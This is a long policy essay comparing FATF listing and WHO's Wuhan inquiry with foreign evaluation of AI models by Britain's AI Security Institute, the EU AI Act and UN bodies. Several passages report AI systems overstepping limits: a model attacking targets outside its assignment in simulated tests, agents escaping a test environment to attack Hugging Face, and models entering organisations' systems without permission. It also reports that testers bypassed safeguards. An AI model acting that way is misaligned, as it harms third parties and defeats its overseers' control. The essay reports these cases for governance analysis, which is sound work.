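FATF's plenary meets three times a year. It can overrule a finding or a rating only by consensus, and the assessed state has no vote, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. On a strict reading, a single member that sides with the assessors can therefore keep a harsh rating in place against all the others. Trade rulings at the World Trade Organization likewise stand unless members agree to alter them.

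The assessed state can still contest the findings by commenting on two drafts, meeting the team in person and speaking at the plenary. A working group tries to settle disputed issues before the plenary, where members usually discuss five, and at most seven, from each report in a debate of three or four hours. Three outside reviewers comment on the draft, but FATF's procedures give them no power to change it. The plenary either adopts the report or sends it back for amendment. Once adopted, it is FATF's report rather than the assessors'.

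This arrangement addresses one worry about peer review, that governments will trade lenient ratings, because such deals are less useful when any government outside them can refuse to go along. Assessors can still come under pressure before the plenary and may soften a rating to avoid a fight. However, when the draft goes to all members, the assessors have to explain what they changed after the outside reviewers commented.

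### Lists instead of a treaty

The final ratings largely decide what happens next. Most states report back after about three years. Those with the worst results go to a review group and can end up on one of two public lists. States on the "grey list" have promised to carry out a plan of reforms under increased monitoring. FATF calls on other governments to make their banks apply extra checks to dealings with states on the "blacklist" and, in the gravest cases, to take countermeasures against those states. In 2025 the blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

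The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) needs agreement among its members to list a state, so an objection can help that state. In February 2018 the United States and several European governments wanted to put Pakistan on the grey list. China, Turkey and the Gulf states' representative objected at first, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced a reprieve. Two days later only Turkey still objected. Reuters reported that under FATF's rules one country's opposition could not stop the motion. Pakistan was added to the list that June and stayed on it until October 2022.

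FATF's consensus rule is therefore looser than NATO's, though a larger group of objectors can still block a decision. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but its members have repeatedly failed to agree on Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

Banks often treat customers from grey-listed countries differently, although no treaty obliges them to and FATF does not ask them to apply extra checks to every such customer. They do so because regulators fine them heavily for handling dirty money, and small customers in a listed country may not be worth the risk. The European Union also copies much of the list into its own law, which does require extra checks. The government of a listed country therefore faces complaints from its own importers and banks rather than from FATF.

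States outside FATF have faced this pressure since 2000, when it began to publish a list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. It named 23 of them over two years, most of which had no say in the criteria. Under the present rules, a jurisdiction that stays out of the regional bodies, or that will not allow timely publication of its evaluation, can be referred on that ground alone for the same review that an unfavourable report would trigger.

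### Does listing work?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Some of this very large estimate may reflect problems the listed countries already had, although the statistical method is designed to allow for them.

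*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) examines records of payments between banks. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The study found little evidence of an effect on trade. Grey-listing therefore seems to have real costs, but estimates of their size depend heavily on what researchers count.

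The effect on governments is better established. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed states were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the form FATF recommends, and attributed this to pressure from banks and investors. Passing a law is a modest achievement, however, and none of the three studies shows that listing reduces money laundering itself, which nobody can measure well.

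Poorer countries have long complained that FATF's lists mainly name them. In 2016 the United States received the lowest rating on rules that reveal who owns a company, but it was never listed because its other ratings were good enough to avoid it. FATF partly accepted the complaint in October 2024. It now concentrates on FATF members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors, and it gives the least developed countries more time.

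### The WHO mission to Wuhan

WHO has weaker powers. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, it can ask a government about a suspected outbreak and offer to help assess it on site, but it has no right to inspect without the government's consent. If the government declines the offer, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, WHO's conference of all members, asked the director-general to help find the animal source of the COVID-19 virus and its route to humans. According to WHO (2021), the request was to work with other international organisations "and countries", which left WHO to negotiate the terms of any visit with China.

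The two sides settled the terms over the following months. The draft of 31 July 2020 (WHO, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would review hospital records and death registers from before December 2019, interview early patients, test stored blood and sewage, and trace the animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan market. The results would shape longer studies, which might be elsewhere in China or in other countries. China and WHO both had to agree on the composition of the international team. The first phase would build on Chinese scientists' existing work and avoid duplicating it, so the international team would depend on Chinese data from the start.

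The document commits the team to "not excluding any hypothesis". But its list of studies includes no laboratory audit, although a laboratory leak was already a prominent theory. Laboratory workers appear only as one of several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing.

In November 2020 the United States complained that the terms of the WHO-led inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus had not been negotiated transparently and did not match the mandate the members had agreed (Nebehay, 2020, *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins*). The complaint about transparency was fair. But the Assembly had told WHO to work with countries and had given it no right of entry, so WHO could only accept China's terms or send nobody.

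The team was in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021 and spent the first two weeks in quarantine. It visited hospitals, the market and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Seventeen Chinese and 17 international experts then signed a joint report. In it, they judged transmission through an intermediate animal likely to very likely and a laboratory incident extremely unlikely.

The international members could not check much of the evidence behind these judgements. Dominic Dwyer, the Australian member, said they had asked for the anonymised records of 174 early patients but received a summary. The United States, Britain, Japan and 11 other governments complained about the lack of access to original data and samples. When the report came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. Xinhua's *China releases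 chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) sets out China's official chronology, which describes the country's conduct as open, transparent and cooperative.

Joint authorship damaged the Wuhan report more than the short visit did, because the host state's experts had to agree to every line. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had accepted a discussion of the laboratory hypothesis only on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. By contrast, a state under FATF evaluation can dispute a finding but cannot vote on it.

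### The second phase

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase of the study into COVID-19's origins. DW's *China slams WHO's 'arrogance' over COVID probe* reported that WHO wanted raw data and a full audit of the research laboratories near the first human cases. On 22 July China's vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, said, "It is impossible for us to accept such an origin-tracing plan," according to AP's *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins* (2021). He called the laboratory-leak theory a rumour that ran counter to common sense and science.

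China saw a plan that returned to the laboratories as a new mandate, and it had some basis for this in the text. The terms provided for a second phase that would build on the first, and the joint report had just rated a laboratory incident as extremely unlikely. But the same terms ruled out no hypothesis, and the first phase had included no study that could have tested this one, so the report's rating was a poor reason to refuse an audit.

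WHO then created a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, under terms dated August 2021 (WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021)). The group could recommend studies but had no more access than the first team. In June 2025 it reported that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had still not supplied genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients or details of the Wuhan laboratories' work. The refusal had somewhat damaged China's reputation but had very few other consequences for it.

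### The proposal for guaranteed access

In May 2020 the Assembly had also ordered a review of the international response to the pandemic. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the 13-member Independent Panel, which included the Chinese physician Zhong Nanshan. The panel's report, *COVID-19* (2021), traces the problem to the rule on entry. WHO needs the state's permission for each mission, there is no system for giving it in advance, and negotiations over access are often lengthy.

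The panel wanted the Assembly to empower WHO to investigate dangerous pathogens in any country. States would give short-notice access to the relevant sites, provide samples and issue standing visas to international experts, so they wouldn't have to apply during an outbreak. WHO could also publish information about an outbreak without asking the government first. States give the same kind of advance consent to routine nuclear inspections.

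An Associated Press report on Medical Xpress (2021) called the idea contentious because members would have to give up some of their powers. Clark said that sensitivities about sovereignty should "surely not delay alerting the world" to a new pathogen, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*. Her argument is strong for alerts, because a week's delay can let a disease spread to other continents. It is less clearly convincing for an inquiry into origins a year later, when the virus is already everywhere and the inquiry is partly about blame.

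In January 2022 the United States suggested a weaker version of the proposal as changes to the health regulations. A state would have 48 hours to accept or reject an offer of help from WHO. It would make reasonable efforts to let experts reach relevant sites and would have to give its reasons if it refused. Even this version, under which states could still lawfully refuse, was dropped during the negotiations. Neither the amended regulations of 2024 nor the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 gives WHO a right to enter. The Independent Panel complained in *No time to gamble* (2024) that leaders had "too often looked the other way" since its first report.

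### The Pandemic Agreement and its sovereignty clause

The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines, tests and treatments. Its negotiators put much effort into denying that it gave WHO any power over governments. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat authority to change national laws or to make states ban travellers, require vaccinations or impose lockdowns. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) links the clause to false claims online that WHO was trying to take control from countries.

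The clause is broader than it needed to be to rebut those claims. It denies the secretariat any power under the agreement to require states to take specific actions, and admitting a team of investigators is a specific action. The negotiators wanted to reassure voters about lockdowns, but their wording also prevents the secretariat from using this treaty to require the access that the panel had asked for.

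Delegates had hoped to adopt the Pandemic Agreement by consensus. On 19 May 2025 Slovakia insisted on a vote in committee, which approved the text by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia abstained. The United States did not attend. The Assembly's plenary adopted the agreement without objection the next morning.

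WHO's constitution requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to adopt a treaty. The 2025 pandemic agreement received 124 votes in favour and none against, and 59 members took no part in the vote. If the rule had counted all 194 members, the agreement would have needed 130 votes and failed by six.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement has been adopted but is not in force. It needs 60 ratifications, and governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the products made from them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. They missed the first deadline in May 2026. In November they were aiming to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

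### The United States and the health regulations

WHO's members can adopt or amend health regulations by a simple majority, and the changes bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. A government that does nothing is therefore bound, which would not be the case with a treaty. The Assembly adopted the latest amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They added a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps states carry out the rules but cannot punish them.

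The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that vague language risked pulling the country into responses coordinated by WHO, and that the amendments did too little to protect WHO from political influence, especially from China. The amendments took effect for most other states in September 2025. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

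The text gives little support to the first complaint, since WHO's advice under the regulations is still not binding. The second complaint has stronger support, as the Wuhan mission shows. But to resist a powerful host government, WHO would need stronger rights of access, and those would apply in the United States too. American officials proposed a mild version of these rights in 2022. In 2025 their successors wanted WHO to be firmer with China and to have less authority over every other country, which no general rule can achieve.

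### Why states let assessors in

General hostility to foreign scrutiny cannot explain these outcomes. ICAO audited both China and the United States in 2007. FATF assessed the United States in 2016, and an IMF-led team assessed China for the same programme in 2018. These two governments, which gave WHO the most trouble, had let outside assessors grade their laws and officials and had let others read the results.

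The three bodies differ most clearly in what happens when a state refuses an assessment. Other states have a reason to restrict a country's airlines if its government shuts out ICAO's auditors, and banks may reduce their business with a country that shuts out FATF's evaluators. Neither response needs a vote in any council. WHO's rules discourage such penalties. The Independent Panel points out that the procedures around a health emergency are largely designed to prevent unwarranted restrictions on trade and travel, and that officials at every level see only downsides in reporting an outbreak. Preventing these restrictions has a good purpose, because a state that expects to lose tourism will hide an outbreak. But it also leaves WHO without a penalty that other states would impose on a government that refuses a mission.

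It also matters that every member is audited, because a visit then doesn't imply an accusation, and a government that is strict with others can expect the same treatment when its turn comes. The Wuhan team, by contrast, went to one city to investigate a question whose answer might lead to blame for millions of deaths. Thailand could get the flag removed by fixing its regulator, but China would have had no such remedy if the team had found that the virus came from a laboratory.

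These cases cannot rule out a less encouraging explanation, that states accept the assessments because they expose little that a state wants to hide. The auditors and evaluators mostly ask for laws, staffing figures and case files, whereas WHO asked for laboratory records in Wuhan. No state in these three systems opened a closely guarded site to protect its air routes or its banks, so commercial pressure has been tested only where states had little to hide. A visit to check how a government supervises its AI companies would resemble an ICAO audit, but an inquiry into whether a particular company's model had caused a disaster would be much closer to the Wuhan case, and the host would have the same reasons to refuse it.

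## Foreign access to AI developers today: the British institute and the European Commission

Evaluators from outside the United States already examine American AI models without a treaty or a vote by a governing council. The British government's AI Security Institute tests new models with the developers' consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to a model and to fine a company that refuses. American developers have also offered to admit outside evaluators on their own terms.

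### What the British institute sees and publishes

Britain set up the institute in 2023 as part of its science ministry. The major developers give the institute their models before release under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Its staff test the models on tasks in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. They also try to break the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with dangerous requests.

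In 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results but hold back information that was commercially sensitive or affected national security. It does not certify models as safe. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The headline findings name no company, and the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

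The institute also publishes results on named models, including unflattering ones. On 28 September 2026 it reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs by tampering with software the targets relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

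The institute therefore chooses its own tests and draws its own conclusions. But it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and a bad result has no legal consequence.

### The American block of September 2026

The White House had started to restrict access to new models before it turned to Britain. In June, two of its offices cited security in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a release. The administration also blocked access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and restored it only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But a White House official said that companies took part voluntarily and that the government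 did not approve releases.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

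Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose 25 September story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as explaining that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

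The official also said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Some of these models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, so a government might reasonably want to repair its own networks before others see what the models can do. That would justify a short delay, but it is a weaker reason for shutting out a close ally's testers, who might find dangers that American testers had missed. The claim of a standing policy is also hard to assess, because the British had tested Astra before its release. That test would be consistent with the policy if American testers had already seen Astra, but the official did not say so.

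The British government played the matter down in public. Its statement said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model and that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. British officials were more concerned in private, and told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

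On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph also reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

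The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore does not establish that the institute received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

Reports of the episode mention no law or formal order behind the request. The developers could probably have refused, but they needed the administration's goodwill for their own releases. Keeping out the British testers broke no rule, and Britain had no treaty to invoke or council to complain to. By contrast, a state that keeps out the IAEA's inspectors risks a formal finding against it. The institute's access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the American government, and either can end it without giving a reason.

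### How the Commission can examine a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are established (scope clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models, called "models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

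The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. A full case would run as follows, though the Commission can stop at any step.

1. Dialogue. Officials usually begin with informal technical talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".
2. A request for information. Under Article 91, on the European Commission's website, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The company must answer, and it remains responsible if its lawyers reply for it and get something wrong.
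3. An evaluation. Under Article 92, on the same European Commission site, the AI Office may test the model itself on either of two grounds. One is that the information from step 2 is not enough to judge compliance. The other is a need to investigate systemic risks in the EU, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
4. Access. The Commission adopts a decision that tells the provider what access to give, by what technical means and by when.
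5. Measures. Under Article 93, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If the provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
6. A fine. Article 101, also on the European Commission's site, allows fines for breaking the Act, for failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, for ignoring a measure, and for refusing access to a model. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

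The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The details of steps 4 and 6 come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect. Access can include a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access to the model as the provider's own employees have.

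It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could learn the tests from the logs and train its next model to pass them. But logs also help a company detect theft, so a developer might reasonably worry about unrecorded access to its weights. The regulation lets the Commission order this only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, and the Commission and the provider could easily disagree about how far that is.

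The Commission can skip some of the six steps in an emergency. If there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests a breach, it can order a model taken off the European market before opening proceedings for a fine.

### Who decides in Brussels

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission and has no separate authority. The Commission's 27 members, one from each EU country, decide by a majority of all members, or 14 votes. They usually agree without voting and can delegate decisions to a single commissioner or to senior officials.

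Member states do not vote on individual evaluations. The AI Office must consult their representatives on the AI Board before it starts one, but does not need their approval. France, for example, could not veto an evaluation of the French developer Mistral. Governments voted earlier, when they adopted the Act and when a committee of their representatives gave a favourable opinion on the implementing regulation. Such an opinion needs a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Routine nuclear inspections divide decisions in a similar way.

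The Commission can send its own staff or appoint independent experts. It picks these experts after a public call, from a standing list, from the Act's scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

The provider can object to an expert in writing, but only the Commission can dismiss the expert. It may do so if the expert's independence is in serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect secrets, or if the provider's objection clearly proves that the expert never met the criteria. Companies thus have less influence over who inspects them than states have at the IAEA, where a state can reject individual inspectors.

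Most of the leading developers are American, but the American government has no seat in any of these bodies and could fairly object that it never consented. The EU answers that it regulates only what companies choose to sell in Europe, so a company can avoid the rules by not selling there. This is a good answer for models on sale in Europe, but a company with many European customers would lose a lot of revenue by leaving.

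### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

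In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked how providers protect their models against theft and other physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor them after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

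The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

The requests followed two sets of incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered three organisations' computer systems without permission. A Commission spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with both companies but gave no details, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

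Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Another part of the Act allows a company to decline a "simple request", but Article 91 has no such exception, so the recipients must reply. By early December 2026, published accounts of enforcement described requests for information but no evaluation under Article 92, so the power to demand weights remained untested.

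### How far the powers reach into the United States

An EU regulation can oblige an American company to give access, but it cannot authorise European officials to enter an office in San Francisco. This limit may matter little for inspecting a model's weights, because the provider can let evaluators examine them remotely on its own servers, and the implementing regulation does not mention handing over a copy. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model in Europe.

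The Commission can obtain a company's files more easily than it can question its staff. Articles 91 and 92 place duties on the company and those who legally represent it, but give the Commission no power to question an individual engineer. The "employee-level" access in the implementing regulation is access to the company's model, not to its employees. Officials can send the company written questions, but they cannot compel a researcher in California to say whether the answers are complete.

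An amendment to the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, took effect in July 2026 and lets Commission officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the national police if a company obstructs them. A judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question the need for the inspection. American law, by comparison, requires a criminal search warrant when an owner refuses a chemical challenge inspection.

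But Article 75a allows inspections only at premises in the EU, and only of AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the underlying models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the model, along with those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT qualifies because OpenAI built both the product and its models. Officials could therefore inspect a developer's Dublin office over its chatbot, but not its American laboratory.

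From Dublin they might still obtain some records stored in America, because Article 75a covers data on any medium. Under different rules, the Commission ordered the European subsidiaries of the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech to hand over emails stored in China, and in 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend that order. The ruling was only interim, and it concerned emails rather than the weights of an AI model.

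The US government could also forbid a developer to comply. The developer would have to disobey either Washington or the Commission, and the events of September suggest that it would obey Washington. The Commission could respond by removing the model from the European market, but this would punish European users along with the company, and the Commission would still know no more about the model.

The largest gap in the Commission's powers is over models that developers do not offer in Europe. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at its launch, so it was probably outside the Commission's reach. Developers may restrict other models in the same way, or use them only internally, if they consider them too dangerous for general release. The Commission therefore has the most power over models that developers already consider safe enough to sell.

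### Evaluators chosen by the developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a model during its development, whereas the British institute usually sees one shortly before release.

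On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, which Reuters read as a possible shift towards binding requirements.

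| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it or end its access | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | The British government | The developer can end its access, and the US government can press it to | A voluntary agreement |
| Commission staff or experts | The Commission | The Commission; the EU's courts can annul its decisions | EU law, with fines |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, within any contract | The company's own pledge |
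| Auditor under the accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | A voluntary accord |

The answers in the last two rows are inferences from the fact that both offers are voluntary. News accounts of the pledges and the accord mention no role for foreign governments and no independent body that would choose the evaluators or protect them from dismissal. The evaluators would come from outside the company but could still come from the United States, so other states would have to trust American firms to choose their own examiners.

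A company that picks its evaluator can still get an honest report, as financial audits often show. But financial auditors answer to professional regulators and can be sued, while AI evaluators have few comparable constraints. The Commission's independence rules reflect this concern. An organisation with a paid contract to work inside Anthropic would have to disclose the contract if it later applied to evaluate a model for the Commission, and the Commission could reject it for that reason.

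## How states have voted on the UN's role in AI

Britain and the EU arranged to examine AI models without seeking other countries' approval. A worldwide inspectorate would need the support of many more governments. Their votes at the United Nations are the best record of how they view an international role in AI, though none of those votes was about inspectors.

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one drafted by the United States and one by China. The Chinese text urged help for developing countries that want access to AI, and 140 governments supported it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee split 79 to 57 over a Russian text.

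General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations, so they could not oblige the United States or China to admit inspectors. The Assembly could call for an AI inspectorate or adopt the text of a treaty that creates one, as it adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, academics and campaigners. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives the Dialogue's aims as building consensus and closing the digital divide between countries.

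The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publishes a report each year. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and military uses are outside its scope. The panel has no right to test models, demand company records or visit laboratories, so it doesn't need a host state's consent. It depends instead on what developers and other researchers choose to publish.

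The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its science and culture agency (UNESCO), and its office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The secretary-general then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list, so a government that distrusted one expert could oppose that person only by abstaining or voting against all 40. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country.

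Supporters wanted different things from the new bodies. Iraq, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries and China, gave priority to sovereignty, training and a real say in the rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue.

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It could easily have requested one, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

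### Two votes against the panel

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 nominees to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*).

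The American delegate said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the selection of members opaque.

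These complaints are about bias and a mandate that may grow. The charge of overreach is weak when applied to the panel itself, which summarises research and regulates nobody. The complaint about selection is slightly stronger, because governments had no say over individual names. But Lederer's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese.

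Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, whom it linked to Russian institutions including a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules for how they use evidence and handle disagreements. Governments would probably press an inspectorate harder on both points because its findings would concern named companies.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue met in Geneva. The panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI but may have to act before the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel described the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It could explain the incident to every government but had no power to demand OpenAI's logs to check the published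 accounts.

### Twenty-two leaders ask for verification

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times (2026) counts 22 signatories, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa.

The leaders called for more than any text the Assembly has adopted. They asked developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution under the UN that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems pass defined levels of capability.

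The signatories did not specify who would verify what or which levels of capability would count. A leader can also support "exploring" an institution without promising to admit its staff.

The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The absence of the United States and China, the two main host states, matters most. France's absence is hard to read as opposition, since two days later its foreign minister asked for a global mechanism within the UN. President Macron was also promoting a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

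### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

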